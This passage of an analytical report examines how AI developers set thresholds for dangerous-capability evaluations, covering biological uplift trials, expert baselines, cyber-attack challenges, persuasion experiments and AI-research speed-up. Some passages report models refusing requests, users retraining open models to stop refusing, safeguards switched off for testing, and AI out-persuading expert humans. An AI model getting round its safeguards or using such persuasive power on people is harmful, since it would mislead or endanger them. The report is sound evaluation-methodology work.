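The thresholds for success also have a weak basis. Amazon took them from databases of past plots, some of which offer few cases. For example, someone used the material in 3 of 42 radiological plots, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 19%. No recorded biological plot caused 100 casualties, so Amazon used the four that caused at least ten. The method also sets the highest delivery threshold, 55%, for chemical weapons, because past attackers used those most often. A model would therefore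 fail the test only if it made chemical plans look very likely to succeed, even though chemical plots have most often led to an attack.

After the study, Amazon trained the model against the radiological uplift it had found and updated its content filters. It reports that the revised model did not exceed the thresholds in repeat tests. That is encouraging, but the paper describes the original radiological result as only slightly above the threshold, so even an unchanged model might have fallen below it on a retest. It would be better to require the retest's uncertainty interval to exclude a worrying gain.

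### Rule-out and rule-in lines

Using separate rule-out and rule-in thresholds leaves a grey zone for uncertain results. For the two long virology tasks that Claude models performed by themselves in 2025, Anthropic set these thresholds at 50% and 80%. Claude Opus 4 scored above 80% on one task and in the grey zone on the other, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored in the grey zone on both.

The grey zone has to be at least as wide as the error in the test. If a task had 40 equally weighted parts and a model got 65% of them right, the 95% interval for its true score would run from about 50% to 80%, the same range as Anthropic's grey zone. If the zone were narrower, chance would often determine the verdict.

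The number of attempts matters as much as the thresholds. Anthropic reported the best of five attempts for the first task and a "pass@5" score for the second, which counts a success if any of five attempts works. If all parts of the second task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a pass@5 score of 50% would mean a 13% success rate per attempt, and a score of 80% would mean 28%. Allowing several attempts is sensible, since an attacker can also ask again. But a developer that kept the same thresholds and allowed only one attempt would be using a much more permissive test, because more capable models could stay below the thresholds.

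A grey zone is useful only if a score in it has consequences. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in line, and it kept the weaker safeguards for that model. Anthropic had other evidence that Sonnet 4 was less capable, including its lower uplift ratio and the judgement of outside experts, so the decision may well have been right. But scoring below the rule-in line on these tasks is not by itself a reason to clear a model, because every score in the grey zone is below that line.

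### Intermediate warning levels

Some AI safety writers want developers to add warning levels below the most serious capability thresholds. They argue that defining a threshold by a complete weapon biases developers towards concluding that a model hasn't crossed it. An evaluator needs evidence about nearly the whole process to show that a model has crossed the threshold, which nobody can ethically test, while a developer can deny it by pointing to one missing or uncertain step. Developers still act on partial evidence, but at their own discretion. For example, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its CB-2 threshold but still added protections against the risk that threshold covers.

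This proposal would keep the high thresholds, but developers would also commit to lower triggers that they can measure. A trigger might be a fall in the time people need for a difficult step, or in how much a human has to correct the model's work. If a model reached a trigger, the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards or justify not doing so.

Testing single steps can give earlier warning of uplift than testing the whole process. Suppose an attack has four independent stages, and people succeed at each 30% of the time. About 0.8% would complete all four. If a model doubled the success rate at one stage, about 1.6% would. In a trial of the whole process with 100 people in each group, we would expect about one success without the model and two with it. A trial of the same size on that stage alone would compare 30% with 60%, and would detect the difference about 99% of the time.

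The main objection is that a trigger at a single stage could bring in costly safeguards for a small increase in risk. In the same example, the model doubled success at one stage, but the share of people who completed the whole attack rose by less than one percentage point. More triggers also mean more false alarms, and developers may start to explain them away. In the Active Site trial, a trigger set at a ten-point gain on any core task would have fired for growing cells, where the group with model access led by 13.5 points, even though that group was no more likely to complete all the core tasks.

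Warning levels still seem worth having if there are few of them and each leads to a modest response, such as a larger trial or closer monitoring of users. They fit the available evidence better than a threshold that nobody can test directly. However, the developer still has discretion because it chooses the steps and the triggers. Some of the steps may also have to stay secret, since a list of the obstacles that matter most would help an attacker.

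### Who should bear the burden of proof

Using an equivalence test instead of an ordinary significance test shifts the burden of proof from those who claim a model is dangerous to those who claim it is safe. This gives developers a reason to run better trials, because a small or careless trial leaves the worrying effect inside the confidence interval. Developers also control access to the model and the budget for testing it, so they are in the best position to produce the evidence.

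The argument against it is that a developer may be unable to meet the burden even if its model is harmless. At Active Site's cost of $1.9 million for 153 people, a trial with 365 people in each group would cost about $9 million, and newer models would probably be on sale before it finished. If every inconclusive result counted as dangerous, nearly every capable model would need the strongest safeguards, and the test would no longer help tell models apart. Legitimate biologists would also face more refusals.

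The costs of the two possible mistakes can help determine how much proof to require. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage if the model is dangerous. They are worth adding if the probability of danger is above 1%. A 7% chance of a doubling, like the one implied by Active Site's analysis, would more than justify them if a doubling would make the model dangerous. Canceling the model instead, at a cost of $500 million, would be worthwhile only if the probability of danger were above 50%.

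The burden of proof should therefore depend on the decision. An inconclusive result is reason enough to add filters and monitoring, which a developer can remove later. Cancelling a useful model calls for stronger evidence of danger. Nobody can take back downloadable weights after release, so it is reasonable to require the developer to rule out a worrying effect first.

### Writing the rule down first

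None of these rules protects against a convenient choice made after the results are in. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to register the primary outcome, the smallest effect they could detect and the smallest that would matter in practice. A safety trial also needs to state what the developer will do with each possible result. An invented rule might read:

| Result for the primary endpoint | Decision |
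|---|---|
| The 90% interval for the uplift ratio is entirely below 2 | Keep the current safeguards |
| The interval contains 2 | Add stronger safeguards now, and review them after a larger trial |
| The interval is entirely above 2 | Add stronger safeguards and keep them |
| More than 40% of the control group succeeds | Ignore the ratio, which can't reach 2.5, and use a 15-point difference instead |

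Evaluators can try out such a rule on simulated results before recruiting anyone. If the model had no effect, with 77 people in each group and a 6.6% success rate, this rule would still fail to clear it about 70% of the time. A developer that finds this out early can recruit more people, choose an easier endpoint or accept that it will probably have to add the safeguards.

Some changes after registration are legitimate. Active Site first registered a standard test for comparing two proportions, but so few people finished that the test would have been unreliable. The team switched to an exact test before it learned who was in which group, so it couldn't know which verdict the change would favour. If researchers change the primary outcome after seeing the data, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that they publish the original analysis alongside the new one.

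## Using expert scores when no trial is run

A large trial can take a year, while a developer can run a set of questions on every version of a model. Much of the published evidence about AI and biological weapons therefore comes from tests that the model takes alone. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined the evaluations of eight AI companies for the research organisation Epoch AI. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Evaluators usually compare the scores with a human baseline, most often the average expert score.

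### From the model's score to a novice's performance

To infer from an expert-level score that a novice with the model would perform like an expert, the evaluator has to make several assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The model's score reflects the skill the test is about | The model finds the answers in published papers instead of working them out |
| The experts' score reflects what experts can do | They had too little time or little reason to try |
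| The questions cover the steps that stop novices | Written questions leave out manual skill, equipment and materials |
| A novice can get the same answers from the model | The novice doesn't know what to ask, or the model refuses |
| A novice can recognise a good answer and act on it | The novice replaces a right answer with a wrong one, or can't carry it out |

Suppose a model answers 45% of hard laboratory questions correctly and experts answer 22%. If a novice asks the model the right question 60% of the time and follows a correct answer properly 70% of the time, the novice solves 0.45 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 19% of the problems. The novice does slightly worse than the experts, even though the model scores about twice as high as they do. With practice, the novice might raise both the 60% and the 70% to 90%, and solve about 36%.

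Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both kinds of evidence for Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. On its own, Beam beat the experts' reference scores on all four biology question sets.

| Test | Beam | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 52% | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 33% |
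| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 14% |

The company also gave ten people without a science background five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with Beam's help. Nine scored zero, and the group averaged 0.4 points. Another ten used a rival open model, Kimi K3. Eight of those scored zero, but one scored 56, and the group averaged 6.6.

The trial had no group without AI, but this matters less than usual because nobody could score below zero, so Beam's average uplift in this sample was at most 0.4 points. Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, which is too strong a conclusion from groups of ten. Even if a quarter of such novices could score above zero with Beam, about one in four groups of ten would include at most one of them. Refusals may also have lowered the scores, since Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests in a separate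 test, and users can train an open model to stop refusing. Even so, access to expert-level answers clearly did not bring these participants to expert level in an afternoon.

### Three expert thresholds

In May 2025, Anthropic used three tests with human baselines to help decide which safeguards Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 needed.

| Test | Content | Threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
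| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Laboratory problems in virology, with text and images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it |
| LAB-Bench | Four tasks: reading figures, understanding protocols, handling DNA sequences and planning cloning work | Human level on all four | Reached it on three |
| Knowledge questions | 33 written questions about biological weapons | As good as experts or better on 27 | Better on 17 |

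The three thresholds look similar, since each compares the model with skilled people, but they differ greatly in strictness.

The experts averaged only 22.1%, even though they had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-areas of virology. The questions are hard to look up, and the marking is strict. Each question lists several statements, and a person or model gets credit only for picking every correct one and no incorrect ones. If a question had seven statements, each judged independently, someone with 80% accuracy on each statement would get about 21% of such questions right, and someone with 91% accuracy would get about 52%. Beam's lead over the experts on this test could therefore come from a fairly modest difference in knowledge. Neither Beam's score nor the experts' score is the chance of success in the laboratory, where people can test an idea and try again.

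Deloitte's biosecurity staff wrote the knowledge questions, and in summer 2024 Anthropic collected answers from three groups: people with science degrees, people with degrees in the field and people with relevant PhDs. Anthropic's system card explicitly describes the model as "proxying for an 'uplifted novice'", which assumes that a novice would get from the model everything it knows.

The threshold for these questions was much higher than expert level. A model exactly as good as a typical expert would beat the expert on about half of the 33 questions. If ties were rare, it would reach the threshold of 27 by luck only about once in 6,000 tries. Opus 4 scored 17, which Anthropic called "well below the threshold of concern" but is about what an expert-level model would get. Sonnet 4 also scored 17, and two older Claude models scored 18. Anthropic considered the grading unreliable because it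 depended on human judgement, so the one-point difference means little.

The LAB-Bench threshold was also strict because one weak skill could keep a model below it. Opus 4 reached human level on protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, but was far below on reading figures. A user who can read a graph may not need the model to do that. Anthropic also ran the test without search or specialist software, which a real user could have added.

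Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench, because it tests practical knowledge relevant to producing viruses. In LAB-Bench's protocol task, the model must find errors that the test's designers put into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct versions.

### What a passed threshold is worth

Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the virologists' average on the VCT, but Anthropic judged it to be below the capability threshold for stronger safeguards and released it under the weaker ASL-2 ones. Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower but still above the virologists, and Anthropic kept the same safeguards for it. The virologists' average therefore couldn't separate the models that needed stronger safeguards from those that didn't.

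Anthropic called the VCT "saturated" for this reason. Ho and Berg use the word for tests on which models approach a perfect score, and they listed the VCT as the one common test that was not saturated. Both uses are reasonable, because the VCT could still rank models in 2025 but its expert average no longer worked as a warning.

A developer can release a model that has passed such a threshold without being inconsistent. Anthropic describes most of its tests as rule-out tests, so a high score only means that the developer has to look for other evidence. But a rule-out test becomes less useful as more harmless models pass it. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and 99% of dangerous models reach the expert score.

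| Harmless models that reach the expert score | Chance of danger if this model falls short | Chance of danger if it reaches the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 71% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 33% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 22% |

Reaching the expert score is a serious warning if only 10% of harmless models reach it. If 90% do, reaching it raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 22%. A low score would still be reassuring, but few capable models would get one.

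This reasoning depends on knowing that the earlier models were harmless. If Anthropic was wrong about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model's VCT score was a correct warning that the company set aside. A developer that sets aside a passed threshold should therefore state what evidence outweighed it, and whether that evidence came from people using the model or from another test of the model alone.

### Other models as the yardstick

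By 2026, some developers had largely stopped using expert scores to decide whether a model was dangerous, and compared it with other models instead. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds, because the model is broadly more capable than models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the company had already treated that way as a precaution. Anthropic still runs automated tests for both thresholds.

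For the higher threshold, CB-2, Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 performed about as well on the automated tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic relied on other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field, and concluded that Opus 5 fell short of CB-2 as well.

An error in judging the earlier model has opposite effects at the two thresholds. If Anthropic was too cautious about Sonnet 4.6, later models get safeguards they may not need. If it was too relaxed about Mythos 5, a model judged similar to it gets weaker safeguards than it should. Comparison with an earlier model is therefore a safer reason to add protections than to leave them out.

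Reflection AI makes the second kind of argument. Beam scored about twice the experts' reference on the pathogen test, but so did several of the 12 other open models the company tested. The lowest-scoring of the 12 got 48.3%, against the experts' 31%. The company rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which under its policy means no material increase over comparable open models. Its report gives the expert scores as context, and exceeding them did not affect the rating. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the baseline in such comparisons can keep rising, because each stronger model makes the next look ordinary.

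Anthropic recognised this risk in 2025 when it used a set of creative biology questions that had no completed human baseline. The test's designers expected experts to score about 10%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored 41%. Anthropic treated a similar score as weak evidence that a new model was safe. Opus 4 scored 45%, which was within the margin of error, but Anthropic did not count this as strong evidence because of what it called a "frog-boiling effect".

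### Building a sound human baseline

Expert baselines often come from few people, so their averages are uncertain. The table assumes that individual experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Experts tested | 95% margin of error on their average |
|---|---|
| 10 | ± 11 points |
| 30 | ± 6 points |
| 100 | ± 3 points |

If ten experts averaged 22%, a model that scored 30% would pass the threshold, but the true expert average could also be 30%. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper on human baselines by Wei and colleagues for the advice to choose the sample size with a power calculation. In this example, an evaluator would need about 30 experts for an 80% chance of detecting the eight-point gap.

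The number of questions limits precision too. With 100 questions, a model's score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points. Running the test three times, as Reflection AI did, reduces the effect of variation between runs but can't show how the model would do on different questions. The top five models on the pathogen test scored within one point of each other, so readers can infer almost nothing from their order.

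McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to report the conditions under which people took the test, and they give these details for their invented baseline of 15 experts.

| Choice | In the invented example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Existing expert network, referrals and authors of recent papers; 13 of the 15 were in the United States | Friends and colleagues may share the same strengths |
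| Specialty | Microbiologists averaged 71.2% on one topic in their field and 58.3% on a topic outside it | A model scoring 65% beats them on only one of the two |
| Time | Eight hours in total, about 7.5 minutes a question | Rushed experts score lower |
| Tools | Internet and basic modelling software, but no AI | Experts without their usual tools score lower |
| Pay | $200 an hour, plus $50 to $200 for high scores | Bored experts score lower |

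The largest bonus in the example adds only an eighth to the $1,600 an expert earns for the eight hours. The experts would probably try harder if more of their pay depended on their score.

Whether to test experts inside or outside their specialty depends on the threat. If the policy concerns whether a model could replace a leading specialist, the right comparison is with specialists tested in their own field. But this comparison misses the advantage of a model that can answer questions in every field, which an attacker would need several experts to cover. An evaluator could therefore also test a small team of experts who are allowed to consult each other.

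Matching questions to specialties creates another difficulty, because each expert answers a different subset while the model answers every question. If experts get the easier questions, their average will be too high, and the model will look weaker than it is. A fairer method is to compare each expert's score with the model's score on the same questions. Developers sometimes also shorten a test to save experts' time. McCaslin and colleagues, again citing Wei and colleagues, ask developers to disclose this because the scores may no longer be comparable.

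Most of the other mistakes lower the experts' score, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Erring on the side of caution in this way still does harm, because models pass the threshold early, the developer finds other reasons to release them, and staff get used to ignoring the threshold.

The baseline should also include novices with only the internet. If they averaged 20% on a test where experts averaged 22%, expert-level answers would help them very little. The gap is much wider on the VCT, where novices without AI scored about 5% in the Scale AI and SecureBio study.

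When a human baseline is impractical, or models beat experts so easily that it is no longer informative, developers can ask a panel of experts which scores would worry them. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, eight biosecurity specialists agree over three rounds that a score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. Experts can set such a threshold well above expert level, so it may stay useful for longer, but it relies on their opinion about what a score means in practice.

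### Unequal time and money

People and models also need comparable resources. Rushed experts, like those in the Scale AI and SecureBio study's comparison, may score far below what they could in a day, which makes the model look more capable by comparison. Giving the model too few resources can make a dangerous model look safe.

Outside reviewers raised this concern in September 2026 about Claude Mythos 5.1. In one automated test for CB-2, a task on modelling and designing RNA sequences, people had at most two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the units of text in which developers measure a model's work. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. (Two to three hours at those wages would cost $300 to $750, which alone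 would be 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens.)

Equal spending isn't necessarily the right standard either. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which would be unlikely to limit itself to $50 of computing. The reviewers recommended that Anthropic give the model more computing, show how its score changes with the amount, or justify the limit. Showing how the score changes would be the most informative. If a model reached 60% of the experts' score for $50, 80% for $500 and 100% for $5,000, reporting only the first result would be badly misleading.

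The reviewers still agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have reached CB-2. Anthropic's case depended mostly on experts' judgements of the model, which the low budget on one automated test didn't overturn.

### Cheap tests and their critics

Ho and Berg argue that these tests can reassure but can't show that a model is dangerous, because question sets almost never capture the complexity of real work. They point out that written questions don't test physical laboratory skill and barely test whether an attacker could get a suitable laboratory without attracting attention, two gaps that sceptics of AI-enabled biological attacks emphasise.

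They still find it notable that models have overtaken experts on a test as hard and practical as the VCT. They think Anthropic was largely justified in adding ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4, because the evidence made the danger plausible and didn't rule it out. To reduce the uncertainty, they suggest regular laboratory trials, perhaps every six months.

Much of the developers' answer comes from Anthropic's distinction between rule-out and rule-in tests. Anthropic says that rule-in tests, which confirm a dangerous capability, are much harder to run and typically involve human trials, so most of its tests are meant to rule the capability out. It can also repeat these easier tests on several versions of a model during training, as it did for the Claude 4 models. The developer can then notice a rise in the score months before a trial could finish.

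That is a good reason to keep running the tests, but developers also need to act on the warning. They could run a human trial on the first model to reach an expert score, and skip the trial for later models only if the first trial was reassuring and the later models were not much more capable. Developers would also have to replace tests that most models pass. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 noted that Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. This concerned them because tests that depend on experts may become too slow as models improve.

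Expert scores can also count towards a decision without settling it. In an example rule from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer raises a model's risk level if the model meets at least three of five conditions, which the developer has shared with government institutes before testing. One condition is a score above the expert average on two or more benchmarks, and another is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices. The other three concern attempts to get past the safeguards, internal tests of threat scenarios and the opinion of an expert panel. A model that met only the benchmark condition would have to meet two more before the developer raised its risk level.

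## Comparators and thresholds in cyber, persuasion and AI research

In cybersecurity, persuasion and software work, researchers can measure something closer to the real outcome than with biological weapons. They can have volunteers try to break into a practice network, ask strangers for real donations, or time programmers at their usual work. The result still depends heavily on the comparator.

### Security challenges with and without a model

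The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the control group had no AI.

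The trial included three attack chains, each a series of challenges that together made up a complete operation. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills. The uplift in completed chains was generally not statistically significant. The novices' gain would have exceeded a threshold of 15 points, but the trial was too small to detect a gain of that size reliably. If half the participants were novices and 20% of novices finished without AI (both figures are invented), the trial would detect an 18-point gain only about 40% of the time.

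AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because the models gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. An evaluator who counted only finished chains would miss most of this uplift. It could matter outside the trial if it keeps would-be attackers from giving up early.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. These figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, their long times would make the assisted group look slower, so the figures could understate how much time AI saves an individual.

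Half the participants with AI also had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with at least some safeguards working, and a model with its safeguards removed might have helped more.

RAND then tried the same challenges with newer AI and no participants. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run programs and work through many steps by itself. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck.

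Sperisen and colleagues conclude that these attacks are now accessible to anyone who can install Claude Code. That is probably right, but they didn't test this with novices. The retest also changed both the models and the way of using them, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A group of novices using 2025 models inside such a tool would have separated the two effects.

The retest used AI available in April 2026, and RAND published the original trial in late May. Readers who saw only the trial would have concluded that AI gave little measurable help, although a newer tool could already complete the whole task.

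Other evidence conflicts with RAND's on who gains most from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day competition run by the company Hack The Box. In it, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 teams were human-only. Experienced teams did much better with AI, while less skilled teams got weaker results. The article mentions no random assignment, so the experienced teams that used agents may have been stronger to begin with. RAND's trial is better evidence about novices using chatbots, but it can't show how well novices direct agents.

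### Rating tasks by an expert's time

AISI also tests models alone, and uses human experts to measure how hard the tasks are. It assigns each task the time a security expert would need, then estimates how long similar tasks can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this limit was 16 minutes of expert time for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

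AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. If every time were double the true one, the model's true figure would be 8 minutes instead of 16, but the rate of progress would stay the same because every model's figure would be doubled. An error that affected only the long tasks would distort the rate of progress as well. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and timed few experts on them.

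In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Over a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 94 at the newer rate and 45 at the older one. By the time of the report, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure the model's limit.

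AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes models easier to compare over time but understates what they can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a figure.

An expert-time rating doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't show what a novice would achieve with or without the model. It is still better evidence of uplift in hacking than a question set is in biology, because an agent can carry out a digital task from start to finish, while a person has to do the lab work in biology. If novices almost always fail unaided and only have to start the agent, their absolute uplift will be close to the agent's success rate. Refusals or trouble installing the software would reduce that uplift.

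Researchers can also compare an agent directly with professionals, as *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* does on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent called ARTEMIS placed second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. If those ten were a random sample of the profession, the 95% interval for the share of professionals it would beat runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Existing agents, including OpenAI's Codex, did less well, and if the researchers had tested only those, they would have reported that the professionals were ahead.

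AISI's hardest test so far compared new models with an older one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both new models broke into a well-protected practice network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. This shows rapid progress between models, but as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI had also switched off their safeguards, and no security team was there to respond.

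GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. To judge how much the model adds to the threat, an evaluator would also need to know what a skilled human team would charge for the same job and how often the team would succeed.

### Persuasion against experts and ordinary people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. In the first three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a person. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

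AI moved opinions about 13 points further than the neutral chat did. The table shows how the human persuaders compared.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) | AI's effect divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
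| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. (The last row uses the AI results from the coaching experiment. Compared in the same way, AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points, so coaching closed about a third of the gap.)

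Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI's lead was greater than zero. That is a reasonable threshold for claiming that AI beats experts, but it doesn't show how much persuasion would be dangerous. If a developer instead required stronger safeguards at a ratio of 2, AI would cross the threshold against ordinary people but not against any other group in the table.

Beating a static message, such as a leaflet, would be a much weaker result than beating a human persuader. A leaflet can't answer objections, so an ordinary person might beat it too, and the result could simply show that conversation works. Beating ordinary people in conversation rules out that explanation, but a campaign that can hire professionals might still gain nothing from the AI. If the AI also beats professionals, even a well-funded campaign could improve its text conversations by replacing them with AI.

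The right comparator therefore depends on who would use the AI. A lone fraudster can't hire a debating champion, so the row for ordinary people is probably the most relevant. For a government or a large company, the most relevant row is the one for professionals. The AI conducted its conversations alone, so none of these comparisons measures how persuasive a person with AI would be.

The researchers also tested the AI at roughly human length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, which suggests that its advantage comes mostly from how much information it can supply. The restricted AI would be a poor comparator for a safety decision, though, since nobody running a real campaign would impose those limits.

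In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence, about 3.2 times as much. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years, so they were a demanding comparator, at least for text conversations.

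The results also depend on when researchers measure them. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the opinion experiments, five to ten months after their conversations.

| When measured | AI's effect (points) | Human persuaders' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 12.9 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Months later | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

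The ratio of the AI's effect to the human persuaders' effect rose from 1.8 to 4.8 as both effects almost disappeared. The later ratio means little, because the human persuaders' remaining effect could easily be zero. In the donation experiment, researchers could no longer detect an effect from either AI or canvassers after about four and a half months.

Reach also matters, because an AI that beats every expert in conversation could still shift average opinion less than an advertisement if few people talk to it. Participants were paid, and conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes, so people may be less willing to have them outside a study. Suppose an advertisement shifts everyone who sees it by 1 point, while only 2% of the same people would talk to an AI that shifts them by 13. The advertisement would move the group's average opinion by 1 point, and the AI would move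 it by 0.26.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Whether people in these conversations felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People can be just as wrong about how much AI helps them at work.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source software they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The comparator was therefore the same developers working with their usual tools but no AI.

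| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 minutes |

If METR had only surveyed the developers, it would have reported that AI made them 1.25 times as fast, when they actually worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. They may have misjudged this because work feels quicker when it takes less effort. These developers knew their projects very well, and a newcomer might have gained more. But the result shows that even experienced people who have just done the work can get the direction of the effect wrong.

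METR began a second round with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026, it estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks where AI might have helped most, and METR concluded that it had to change the design.

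Speed can also be the wrong endpoint. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that a model can improve easily counted measures, such as speed, without improving the skill that researchers care about. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, address this in a planned study of 60 freelance developers who will repair security flaws. Participants will see only some of the tests that their repairs must pass. The team will also ask participants how helpful the AI was and analyse their answers separately from the test results.

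Eight doctoral students took part in a pilot, each repairing two programs with GPT-4o mini and two without.

| Endpoint | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 13.8 minutes | 15.6 minutes |
| Passed the visible tests of ordinary functions | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Passed all security tests, including hidden ones | 8 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The group without the model did slightly better on ordinary functions and slightly worse on security, because two of its repairs worked but were still insecure. The differences are far too small to show which condition is better.

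*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) also combines measured results with self-reports. Its participants detected network intrusions significantly better when they worked with a model, and they reported learning a lot. The improved detection is evidence of uplift, but researchers would have to retest the participants without the model to confirm the learning.

### A doubled pace of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that is attributable to AI. It applies to the output of a whole organisation, so no single task can show whether a model has reached it. "Sustained" excludes a brief run of good results, and "attributable to AI" excludes progress from hiring more people or buying more chips. A threshold based on pace can also cover the case METR raised in its review of Anthropic's February report, in which AI greatly speeds up research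 before it can automate the work.

A company where everyone uses AI has no control group, so the comparator is an estimate of how fast it would be progressing now without AI. If progress is 1.5 times as fast as it was before AI became useful, the uplift from AI is not necessarily 1.5, because the company's speed without AI may also have changed since then.

| Estimated pace without AI (earlier pace = 1) | Reason | Speed-up due to AI | Doubling? |
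|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Nothing else has changed | 1.5 | No |
| 0.7 | Remaining problems are harder | 2.1 | Yes |
| 1.3 | More staff and computing power | 1.2 | No |

The observed pace is the same in every row, but the verdict depends on an estimate that nobody can check directly. A company that compared today's pace with its past trend would be using the estimate in the first row. It could miss a true doubling if research was getting harder, or wrongly report one if most of the gain came from new chips.

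AISI's cyber figures show that a trend alone is weak evidence of what caused it. The estimated doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7, which is a 1.7-fold increase in the estimated pace. AI may have helped to build the models AISI measured, but the same change could have come from more computing power, better training methods or the small number of models in the estimate.

Staff surveys don't require a trend, but they are open to the error METR found, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed. If researchers said that AI made them twice as fast, and they were wrong by the same proportion as METR's developers, their true speed-up would be about 1.3 times. The error could differ in size, or even direction, for other people and newer models.

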